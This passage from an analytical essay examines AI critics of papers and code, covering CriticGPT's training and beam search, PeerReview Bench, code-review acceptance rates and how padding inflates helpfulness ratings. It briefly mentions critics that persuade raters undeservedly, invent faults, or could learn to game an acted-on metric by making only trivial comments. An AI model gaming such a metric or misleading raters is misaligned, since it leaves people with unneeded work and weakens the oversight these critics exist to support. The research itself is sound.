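The value of the missing experiment depends on what the paper claims. If the paper had claimed that some communities resist invasion however the invader arrives, it would have needed the experiment, which might have been worth months of work. The experiment adds much less to a claim about invaders that keep arriving. GPT-5.2 could have proposed adding "These results apply to invaders that arrive repeatedly" and removing any wording that suggests more. This alternative is feasible, and it narrows the claim instead of adding lab work.

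Authors can often respond to a request for more evidence by narrowing the claim instead. This isn't always the better choice, since a paper that claims too little may not be worth publishing. But a critic who mentions only the experiment leaves out the option that takes less work.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of psychiatric and neurological disorders for explaining changes in patients' brains with gene data from healthy people. The expert called this criticism accurate but "non-constructive", because the authors could not fix the problem by changing their data. According to Kim and colleagues, no suitable gene data from patients exist. The expert's label seems too dismissive, because the authors could still tell readers about the limitation in the discussion. Kim and colleagues think a human reviewer would typically have asked for that.

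### Human reviewers and the extra experiment

Human reviewers also ask for too much. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, studied reviews of natural language processing papers. The reviews were written before 2023, when few reviewers could have used a language model. The guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, the field's main reviewing platform, list 14 types of "lazy thinking", in which a reviewer dismisses a paper by a rule of thumb instead of analysing it.

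Some types dismiss what the paper contains, for example because the results are not surprising, the method is too simple or the topic is too niche. Others ask for something more or different:

- The authors could also do an extra experiment.
- The paper lacks a comparison with the latest system.
- The authors should have used another approach.
- The authors tested the method only on a language other than English.

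Purkayastha's team expanded the list to 16 types, and experts labelled 500 passages from the reviews. Requests for extra experiments were the most common type, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. They were also the most common type among 1,276 further passages that a model labelled. GPT-4 had selected the passages as likely examples of lazy thinking, so the ranking does not show how common such requests are in reviews generally.

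The experts found the types hard to tell apart. Their agreement on the type had a kappa of 0.31 with the original guidelines and 0.52 after the team improved the descriptions and added examples. A new group of annotators showed a similar rise.

The team also tested whether seven small open models could detect lazy thinking in 50 passages. Without training or examples, the models scored at best 38% at naming the type of lazy thinking and 70% at the simpler task of telling lazy passages from acceptable ones. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 7% and 51%. After training on the dataset, the best scores on a second set of 50 passages were 59% and 91%, although one model had already reached 89% on the simpler task with a single example in its prompt. Current models are far stronger and would probably do better.

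The task has a more basic problem that a stronger model would not solve. The detectors saw the passage, and sometimes the rest of the review, but not the paper. The human annotators also worked from the reviews, though they could mark a passage as impossible to classify without more information. Under the guidelines, asking for an extra experiment is fair if the existing experiments are insufficient for the paper's claim, which nobody can check without reading the paper. A detector without the paper can therefore recognise a sentence that sounds like an unjustified demand without being able to tell whether the experiment would be worth doing.

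### Rules that limit reviewers' requests

Some venues restrict what reviewers may demand. The journal *eLife* has had a rule limiting requests for new experiments. Under the ACL guidelines, reviewers should list experiments that would merely be nice to have as suggestions, not weaknesses. Authors also don't have to compare their work with papers published in the three months before submission.

These rules give an author grounds to refuse, but reviewers don't always follow them. ACL Rolling Review adopted its list in 2021, yet the organisers of the ACL 2023 conference found that "lazy thinking" made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with the reviews they received. Without a comparable figure from before the list was adopted, we cannot tell whether it reduced the problem.

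Showing reviewers which passages are lazy seems to work better than giving them only general guidelines. Purkayastha and colleagues had PhD students rewrite 50 reviews. One group had only the guidelines, while a second also saw which passages were lazy and why. Judges found the second group's reviews more constructive in 70% of comparisons and less constructive in 25%. The experiment was small, with two students in each group, and did not measure whether the papers improved. Students with only the guidelines often moved an objection from the weaknesses to the comments instead of rewriting it. This tells the author that the request is optional, but not what the reviewer would give up for it.

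### Do critics forget that they can remove things?

Even unbiased critics would make many complaints about omissions, because every work leaves out far more than it includes. This doesn't explain why critics so rarely say what to cut. Perhaps they don't think of removing anything.

The main evidence about people comes from *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. In one of its experiments, described in Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*, the researchers offered 197 people a dollar to stabilise the roof of a Lego structure. The roof rested on a single block at the corner of a wide pillar. People could add pieces for 10 cents each, or remove the block so that the roof sat directly on the pillar. Only 40 of the 98 people who heard just the price of additions removed the block. Telling the others that removing pieces was free cut the share who added bricks from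 59% to 39%, according to Darden School of Business' *Add value through subtraction*.

In an interview with the University of Virginia, Adams, the paper's first author, discussed whether people had failed to think of removing the block or had thought of it and preferred to add. The reminder, a single sentence, changed what a fifth of them did. It gave them little new information, since they already knew that only additions cost money, so many of those who added bricks had probably not thought of removing one. The reminder could also have reassured some people that the rules allowed removal.

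Language models show a related tendency to add rather than remove, but it varies with the task. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make a pattern symmetrical or edit a news summary. In the first of their two studies, 57% of people's solutions and 71% of GPT-4's added more than they removed. The researchers also made removal easier in some versions. For example, editing the summary required either cutting at least 6 words or adding at least 18. In these versions, people added less often than when adding and removing took equal effort, but GPT-4 added more often. The newer GPT-4o responded as people did when editing the summary, but not when changing the pattern. Both models were more likely to lengthen the summary when asked to "improve" it than when asked to edit or change it.

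The older experiments by Santagata and De Nobili had mixed results for editing. When asked to improve their own summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened them 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59% of the time, while Mistral 7B more often lengthened them. The models' approach also depended on how much the work already contained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always suggested only additions to a soup with five ingredients, but with 50 ingredients, 87% of its suggestions removed something and added something else. This resembles a trade, but the models in both studies were always free to add more, so the results don't show what they would do under a binding limit.

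### Evidence from deleting code

More recent evidence comes from programming. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared fixes by five AI models with human developers' fixes for the same software bugs. Even on bugs that all five models fixed, the models kept an average of 28% to 35% of the code that developers had removed per task. They often added a condition to bypass the old code instead of deleting it. Some of these fixes may be good, since a bug can have more than one solution.

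The team therefore built 200 tasks in which the only correct change was to delete something. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79% of them. To find out why models failed, the researchers gave five of them more and more help:

| Help added | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to delete the code and not work around it | −2.5 to +2.5 points |
| The region of the file that contains the code | 0 to 7 points |
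| The exact lines to delete | 6.5 to 31.5 points |

The models mostly had trouble identifying exactly what to delete. Finding the right region was only a small part of the difficulty, and recognizing that something should be deleted was evidently not a problem. Even when given the exact lines, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. The reminder in the Lego experiment helped people much more than the explicit instruction helped these models, but the comparison is unfair because the models had been asked for a deletion from the start.

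Ebrahimi and colleagues added examples of deletions to a small model's training data, making up about 0.7% of the total. The share of tasks in which the model left unwanted code behind fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but the share in which it deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. Training critics to propose cuts could have a similar side effect.

These experiments tested actors, so they don't show how a critic chooses its criticisms. But they support the requirement that a feasible alternative be specific, because an actor told which words to remove has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

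### Opportunity costs and what remains unexplained

Another possible cause is neglect of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Frederick and colleagues (2009) argued in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* that people often fail to consider this cost. For example, people were less willing to buy a video when reminded that they could keep the money for other purchases.

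An editor who neglects opportunity costs may be willing to cut text but judges each addition as if the space it takes had no other use, whereas an editor who overlooks removal never considers a shorter text. In the Lego experiment, everyone knew the price of adding a piece and many people added one anyway, so ignorance of the price cannot explain their choice. The effect of the reminder about removal is better evidence that they had overlooked an option than that they had undervalued the money.

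The evidence separates some explanations for AI critics' complaints but not others. Complaints that the work omits material it already contains come from misreading, and telling the critic about costs would not prevent them. The criticism of the CERN paper probably came from not knowing the field, since a specialist would have known what CERN releases.

Unrealistic demands are harder to explain. The critic may not know how much work an experiment takes, may know but fail to take it into account, or may have learned to ignore it because somebody else does the work. The first explanation is weak for the bacteria example, because the manuscript described the procedure and GPT-5.2 could have worked out that a parallel experiment meant repeating it. We can't tell from the experts' comments which of the other two is right. We also don't know whether AI critics learned to make these demands from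 human reviewers, who were already asking for extra experiments, or from later training.

A direct test would be to give a critic the same paper under three conditions: with no information about costs, with the cost of each possible experiment, and with those costs plus a request to name what the authors should give up. If the cost information alone stopped the unrealistic demands, the likely cause was a lack of that information. If the demands stopped only when the critic also had to name what to give up, it probably had the information but hadn't weighed it.

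## Nitpicks and invented faults

A nitpick is a critique item that is true but too minor to act on. An invented fault is one that describes a problem the work does not have. The actor can drop a nitpick after reading it once, but an invented fault takes longer to dismiss because somebody has to check the work first. If the actor mistakes an invented fault for a real one, it may also spoil something that was right.

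Serious faults that are cheap to fix can look like nitpicks, since both may come down to a single character. A critic might make these four comments on the medicine leaflet:

| Comment | What it is | Words the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| The dose should be 5 mg, not 50 mg | A serious fault that is cheap to fix | 0 |
| There is no warning about other drugs | A serious fault that is costly to fix | 60 |
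| The leaflet switches between "medicine" and "drug" | A nitpick | 0 |
| The leaflet doesn't explain how to store the tablets | An invented fault, since there is a storage section | None |

A fault's seriousness doesn't determine how much space its repair takes. The length limit can also change what counts as a nitpick. Pointing out that a sentence is four words too long is trivial when the leaflet has room to spare, but useful when the writer needs to free up four words.

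McAleese and colleagues reproduce a real critique that mixes serious and minor points. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT, the team's code critic, caught this security hole and suggested a standard function that compares whole folder names, which takes about one line. It also objected that the code opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything more. The researchers acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other complaints.

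### Why a longer list contains more of everything

Suppose a critic ranks its possible items from most to least promising, and let pₖ be the chance that item k describes a real fault worth fixing. On average, a list of n items contains

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

such faults. The rest of the list, n minus that sum, consists of nitpicks and invented faults. Unless the critic is certain about an item, adding it raises both numbers.

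For example, if the first five items each have a 90% chance of being worthwhile and the next five have a 50% chance, a list of five contains 4.5 worthwhile items and 0.5 bad ones on average. A list of ten contains 7 worthwhile items and 3 bad ones, so precision falls from 90% to 70%. Precision falls only when the new items are worse than the average of those already listed, so a critic with many good points left can write a longer list without lowering precision.

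Some studies measure only whether a critique contains at least one bad item. This penalizes long critiques even when their items are just as good. If each item independently has a 10% chance of being a nitpick, a critique with four items has a 34% chance of containing at least one, and a critique with ten has a 65% chance.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a 2024 model from the GPT-4 family, so current models are far ahead of it. The project is still useful because McAleese's team measured nitpicks and invented faults separately from the faults caught, and built a way to trade off catching more faults against raising fewer trivial or false ones.

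The tasks came from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT, and most of each answer was Python code. The team hired contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. In most of the training data, a contractor inserted subtle bugs into an answer and then described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could run a critic on the altered code, and the team asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this check strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

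The contractors then compared several critiques of the same code and answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The known bug gave the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught it than about whether the critique contained nitpicks. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse in the team's automated tests, probably because less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

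The reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the team used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning. When the critic was in use, a search procedure also generated many critiques and chose one.

The separate answers about nitpicks and fake problems did not go into the reward. Contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but each contractor had to decide how many nitpicks to accept in exchange for one caught bug, and the critic learned from those decisions.

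### What CriticGPT achieved

The team tested the critic on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally and an earlier rater had noticed. On the natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. On the inserted bugs, they preferred critiques from models more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review.

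McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did worse, and consider the most important to be that people made fewer comments when they worked without a model. The human critiques also contained far fewer nitpicks and invented faults than the models' did. CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT, but the researchers still describe its rate as quite high. Training on inserted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted.

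In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on many answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

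These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic picked out, while the 6% comes from a separate set of "flawless" answers that no critic had filtered. The gap therefore reflects the critic's skill at choosing suspicious answers, its help in explaining what was wrong, and perhaps some undeserved persuasion. For the other 76% of flagged answers, the contractor did not find that the critique revealed a substantial problem. This is still a good result for an overseer deciding which answers to recheck, but an actor who revised every flagged answer would do a lot of unnecessary work.

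In another setup, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added or reworded any. These human-machine teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented faults than CriticGPT's, but more than those by people alone. The contractors mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, which suits this problem well because deleting a bad comment takes much less work than finding a bug. But raters did not reward the filtering. They preferred the teams' critiques to human ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, a difference within the margin of error.

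### Choosing among 28 critiques

The search procedure is called Force Sampling Beam Search. A CriticGPT critique consists of highlights, which are quotations from the answer, each followed by a comment. The procedure makes the critic keep adding highlights and uses the reward model to discard the weaker attempts:

1. Force the critic to begin a highlight, and sample four ways of continuing.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
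3. Force each of these to begin another highlight, and sample four continuations of each, which gives eight new critiques.
4. Keep the best two and repeat until there have been four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. The procedure then selects the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

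Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.2 and one with four highlights has a score of 0.6. With a length modifier of 0.2, their totals are 1.6 and 1.4, so the shorter critique wins. With a modifier of 0.4, the totals are 2.0 and 2.2, so the longer one wins. The modifier is the amount of reward the procedure will give up for one more highlight.

McAleese's team tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting as the standard version. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims, so an operator can choose a balance between the two without retraining the critic. Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also be less comprehensive on the natural bugs.

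The researchers did not know which balance was best. The critiques were meant to help people rate answers, and OpenAI would then train a model on those ratings. Finding the best balance would mean collecting a separate set of ratings for each one and comparing the resulting models, which the researchers considered too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they noted that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

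One of their own experiments adds to this doubt. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. Even a critic that finds many bugs may not improve the decisions people make using its critiques.

### PeerReview Bench and the cap on items

More recent figures come from PeerReview Bench (2026), a test that Kim and colleagues built from 78 of the papers in their study of scientific reviews. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's items that an AI judge considers correct, significant and well supported by evidence, so a nitpick counts against it. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best items that the AI reviewer also raises. Each reviewer may list at most five items per paper. These are the results for eight of the twelve models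 tested, all of which newer models have since overtaken:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Items per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 27% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 32% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 30% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 38% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 39% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 14% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53% | 38% | 4.2 |

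Most models in the table show the usual trade-off between precision and recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, with low precision and the lowest recall. The five-item cap also limits recall, because the papers average ten good human items. Even if each of a reviewer's five items matched a different human item, the reviewer could cover only half of them on a typical paper.

Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with a cap of fifteen items instead of five. Its average rose only from 3.6 items to 7.4. Recall rose from 27% to 42%, while precision went from 94% to 95%. The extra items were about as good as the first ones, so five had been too few, which fits the arithmetic above. The number of bad items probably still grew a little, from roughly 0.2 per paper to 0.3, based on multiplying the averages.

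Tools without a cap did worse. OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, listed 18.6 items per paper, with 58% precision and 41% recall. The same model in Kim's system, with a cap of five, had 71% precision and 39% recall. OpenAIReview thus gave authors about four times as many items to read for two more points of recall. The systems also differ in other ways, so the cap may not explain the whole difference.

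The precision figures are probably too high, and they are least reliable on nitpicks. Human experts who rated GPT-5.2's items on almost the same papers found that only 60% met all three standards, while the AI judge found that 89% did. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures are 53% and 75%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 50% and 53%. One likely reason is that, under the judge's instructions, "only pure stylistic preferences and trivial typos are Marginally Significant", so almost anything else that is true and would improve the paper counts as significant. The researchers also found 13 items that a GPT-5.4 judge accepted as correct although both experts had rejected them. AI reviewers wrote ten of these, often in precise technical language.

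The experiment with the higher cap therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can double its list without adding many items that this judge recognises as bad. Experts might consider more of the added items nitpicks than the judge does. Kim's team could test this by asking the experts to rate only the items that appear when the cap rises.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Code review offers evidence from daily work, because a developer who receives a comment has to decide whether to change the code. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on Python projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, analysed developers' replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared suggestions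 by people and AI reviewers across 300 projects. Their results look contradictory until one sees what each team counted:

| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody on the project marks the discussion as resolved | 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor, 54.8% for Codex |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the suggestion | 36.4% for CodeRabbit |
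| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code becomes part of the project | 16.6% for AI reviewers, 56.5% for people |

None of these figures directly measures the share of good comments. CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments on the projects in Lin's study, and developers replied to fewer than one in ten. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, and those who find it trivial may ignore it.

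Marking a discussion as resolved doesn't prove that anyone repaired the fault either. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), a report on the AI reviewer at ByteDance, uses a related measure. It counts a comment as acted on if the code it refers to later changes, and reports a rate of 26.7% for one programming language. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a simple rule of this kind on artificial program histories. The rule treated the fault as resolved in nearly three quarters of the cases where it was still there. The programs were small and invented for the test, so the error rate in real projects may be very different.

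Developers' reasons for rejecting comments are more informative. In Lin's study, they rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to, for these main reasons:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The fault did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker design on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
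| Somebody had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

Invented faults therefore made up about a quarter of all the comments that received a reply. In the second group, the comment was true but the developer had already accepted the trade-off. For example, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a new function, and the developer replied that none was intended "during this prototype phase". The developer had given up robustness for speed, and the comment did not account for the time that error handling would take. Over the two years of data, this group's share of rejections grew while the share of invalid comments fell. As AI reviewers make fewer mistakes about the code, more of the remaining disagreements are about what the developer is willing to give up.

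These studies contain little evidence about nitpicks. Lin's team had no category for them, and the closest was a difference in style. CodeRabbit labelled one comment in that group "Nitpick". It suggested condensing some repetitive tests but added that they were fine as they stood. Cynthia's team sorted 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found only 11 in which a developer dismissed the comment as having little value, compared with 67 in which the comment was incorrect. But only about 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply, and people are presumably least likely to reply to nitpicks.

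Developers may also act on nitpicks because they are easy to fix. In the same study, developers acted on about 70% of comments overall, but on 84% of the small group without any explanation, most of which concerned documentation, naming or layout. A critic trained to maximise the share of comments acted on could learn to make only such comments.

Comments that included replacement code were acted on 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for comments without it. This mildly supports asking critics to propose specific changes. It doesn't show that the replacement code caused the difference, because a critic can write it more easily for a small fault than for a large one.

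Acting on comments has drawbacks as well. Zhong and colleagues found that code grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted AI suggestions than when they adopted human ones. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company where developers accepted 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, but the average time to finish a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the tool was introduced. In one project the time fell by about half, so other factors probably affected it too.

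### What a cap leaves out

A cap on the number of items forces a critic to rank them, and a critic that ranks well will drop its nitpicks first. A word limit is less reliable. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a reviewer told to keep each review under 50 words, and experts still complained that some reviews were wrong, irrelevant or too wordy.

But a cap on the critique doesn't limit how much its suggestions would add to the work. Five items that each ask for 60 more words would fill the whole leaflet. CriticGPT's length modifier has the same limitation, since it controls the length of the critique but not how much code its suggestions would add.

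Ranking faults by importance can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose the leaflet has a wrong digit in the emergency phone number. Correcting it is worth 6 points and takes no extra words. Adding the missing warning is worth 8 points, but only 5 after the cuts that make room for it. A critic that may report only one fault would choose the warning if it ranked by importance, but the phone number if it had to account for the cuts first.

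Asking the critic for a specific edit with each criticism helps but does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues' public reviewing tool pairs every criticism with a specific edit, such as a paragraph to rewrite or a place to insert new text. An author whose page is already full would also need to know what to delete.

A cap may even make trades harder to find. The best trade for the warning was three small cuts. On its own, "The history section could be 20 words shorter" is a poor use of one of five places, because the cut loses a point if nothing replaces it. A critic that ranks its items sensibly would leave it out, and the writer would learn about the missing warning but not the cuts that could make room for it. The critic should therefore put the cuts in the same item as the addition, so that they don't count separately towards the cap.

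## What helpfulness ratings of critiques measure

Whether a critic learns to say what to cut depends on what its developers reward. One common choice is the helpfulness rating, a reader's score for how useful a critique seems. Ratings are quick to collect because the reader needs only the work and the critique. The reader therefore usually gives the score before anyone has tried to follow the advice and found out what it requires giving up.

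### Who rates, on what and when

Scientific conferences have collected ratings on a large scale. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, gathered 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Raters scored each review's overall quality on a seven-point scale. They also said how far they agreed, from −2 to 2, with statements about four criteria:

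- **Understanding:** the reviewer understood the paper well enough.
- **Coverage:** the review covers everything it should.
- **Substantiation:** the reviewer supports the judgments in the review.
- **Constructiveness:** the authors get constructive feedback.

None of these statements mentions the paper's page limit or the work a suggestion would take, so a request could get full marks even if the authors lack the space or time to meet it.

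The raters were the papers' authors, other reviewers of the same papers, the meta-reviewers who oversee reviewing, and outside experts. Authors know best how much time and space a change would take, since they remember how long each experiment took and which paragraphs they could spare. They also care most about the verdict. Goldberg's team found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and one rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other raters had scored them about equally, but the authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. The other groups' ratings showed no strong trend of this kind, but those raters would have had to guess how much time and space a change would take.

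Language models can also rate critiques, but they have their own biases. Goldberg and colleagues cite several studies in which models strongly favoured longer answers when judging other models' work.

When people rate a critique can matter as much as who rates it. For example, the three developers who preferred redesign proposals to plain lists of problems no longer clearly preferred them after working with both. Most of the ratings below come from people who had not yet acted on the feedback.

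### Scores for useless text

A long review may get a high score because it contains more good criticisms or simply because it is long. To separate these explanations, Goldberg and colleagues took ten real reviews and made a second version of each that was longer but no better. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and turned section headings into introductory sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

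The team then randomly assigned 458 outside experts to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version at random, and split ties evenly, the padded version has a 64% chance of having the higher score. It also did better on every criterion:

| Criterion | Gain from padding | Length of the scale |
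|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.56 | 7 points |
| Coverage | 0.83 | 5 points |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 | 5 points |
| Substantiation | 0.31 | 5 points |
| Understanding | 0.25 | 5 points |

Coverage ratings rose most, although the padding covered nothing new. This is worrying for training critics on ratings, because a critique can easily look complete by listing more omissions. However, the trial padded critiques with repetition and filler, so it doesn't show how raters would respond to extra complaints about omissions. The raters were also volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and had not reviewed the papers themselves. People who knew the papers better might have noticed the padding more often.

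Ratings also vary widely from person to person. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave them equal scores, they disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Goldberg's team fitted a simple statistical model that divides the variation in scores into differences between reviews, differences between lenient and harsh raters, and the quirks of individual ratings. The team's estimates imply that differences between reviews account for only about a third of the variation in the outside experts' scores. Averaging over several raters would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of padding, because raters share that bias.

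Even so, ratings carry some information about a review's quality. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which reviewers assessed an invented manuscript with known flaws. Editors tended to give somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws.

### The AAAI-26 survey

The AAAI-26 conference added AI reviews to its human ones and asked people what they thought of both. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 responses, each about one review. Of these, 3,075 came from authors and the rest from reviewers and the senior members who oversee them. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the AI reviews in several stages, including one in which it criticised its own draft.

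Respondents said how far they agreed with statements about the review, again from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine measures and worse on three. These are the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages:

| Measure | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
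| Useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 better |
| Useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |

A longer list of criticisms would produce a similar pattern, with more good points and more bad ones. The advantage in finding errors is probably real, since the same system also caught more planted errors than a single prompt did. The padding experiment makes the thoroughness score harder to interpret, especially since respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long.

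The sizes of these differences are uncertain for several reasons. The survey was voluntary, and only 575 responses came from authors about AI reviews. Even if each response concerned a different paper, they covered only about one paper in forty. Respondents also knew which review the AI had written.

Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so part of each difference in the overall averages may reflect who gave the ratings. Authors may also have marked down human reviews because they resented a recommendation to reject, whereas the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. This could help explain why the differences were larger among authors than among reviewers, although authors may simply have more use for detailed suggestions.

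The 320 usable written comments give a better idea of what people valued. People most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into suggestions that authors could act on. The most common complaint was that the reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others were that the reviews dwelt on minor issues and that their length made extra work for authors and other reviewers. One author, who liked the AI review, wrote that it sometimes read like an exhaustive checklist and did not pick out the issues that mattered most. The same author found remarks about formatting less helpful for a paper that still needed major revision. This is sensible, because the authors may cut the badly formatted passage.

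Biswas and colleagues think the length is easy to fix with tighter limits on the output. Those limits would save reading time but would not limit the work needed to follow the suggestions. The questionnaire could not detect that work because it included statements about whether suggestions were useful, wrong or unhelpful, but none about whether the authors had the time or space to follow them.

### Asking reviewers to be more specific

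A rating records an opinion, but researchers can also observe whether people change anything in response to a critique. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) did this at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* The figures here are from the preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send private comments on the review, not the paper, which the reviewer was free to ignore.

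The system looked for three problems. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific and actionable, pointed them to the relevant passage when the paper seemed to answer their question already, and suggested rephrasing unprofessional remarks. Thakkar's team instructed it not to propose new ideas for the review.

The team randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the chosen reviews that received none were already well written. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. They took up about 18% of all the suggestions. The effects on length and discussion were small but mostly clear:

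| Outcome | Chosen for feedback | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer to that reply | 116 words | 110 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* points out that the first column includes reviewers who ignored the feedback, which dilutes the effect. Reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback added 80 words on average.

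Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of greater engagement. They may be right, but a review that asks for more also takes more words to answer. Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. The team had picked these cases from reviews that incorporated most of the feedback they received, and since updated reviews were usually longer, some of the preference may have been for length. The team did not measure whether the papers improved.

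The study's examples suggest what "actionable" meant in practice. One reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The system suggested asking the authors how they might adapt the method to other tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted in both questions. The revision makes it clearer what the authors should write. It also turns a complaint about scope into a request for more discussion, without indicating what that discussion should replace.

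In another case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The feedback corrected a mistaken complaint about missing results, but the reviewer replaced it with a request for a new experiment.

The team sorted the suggestions into five groups. Nearly half asked reviewers to clarify their concerns about methods. The other four groups covered specific analyses, comparisons or references to add; figures and format; limitations and wider implications; and theory. No group covered what the authors should cut, partly because the system could only improve what reviewers had already written, and reviewers seldom propose cuts.

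A reviewer who changes a review in response to feedback gives better evidence that the feedback was useful than one who only rates it, because making the change takes some work. But a reviewer can spend a minute adding a request that may take the authors a week to address. Accepting the feedback therefore shows only that it was worth a minute of the reviewer's time.

### What authors did with feedback they had rated

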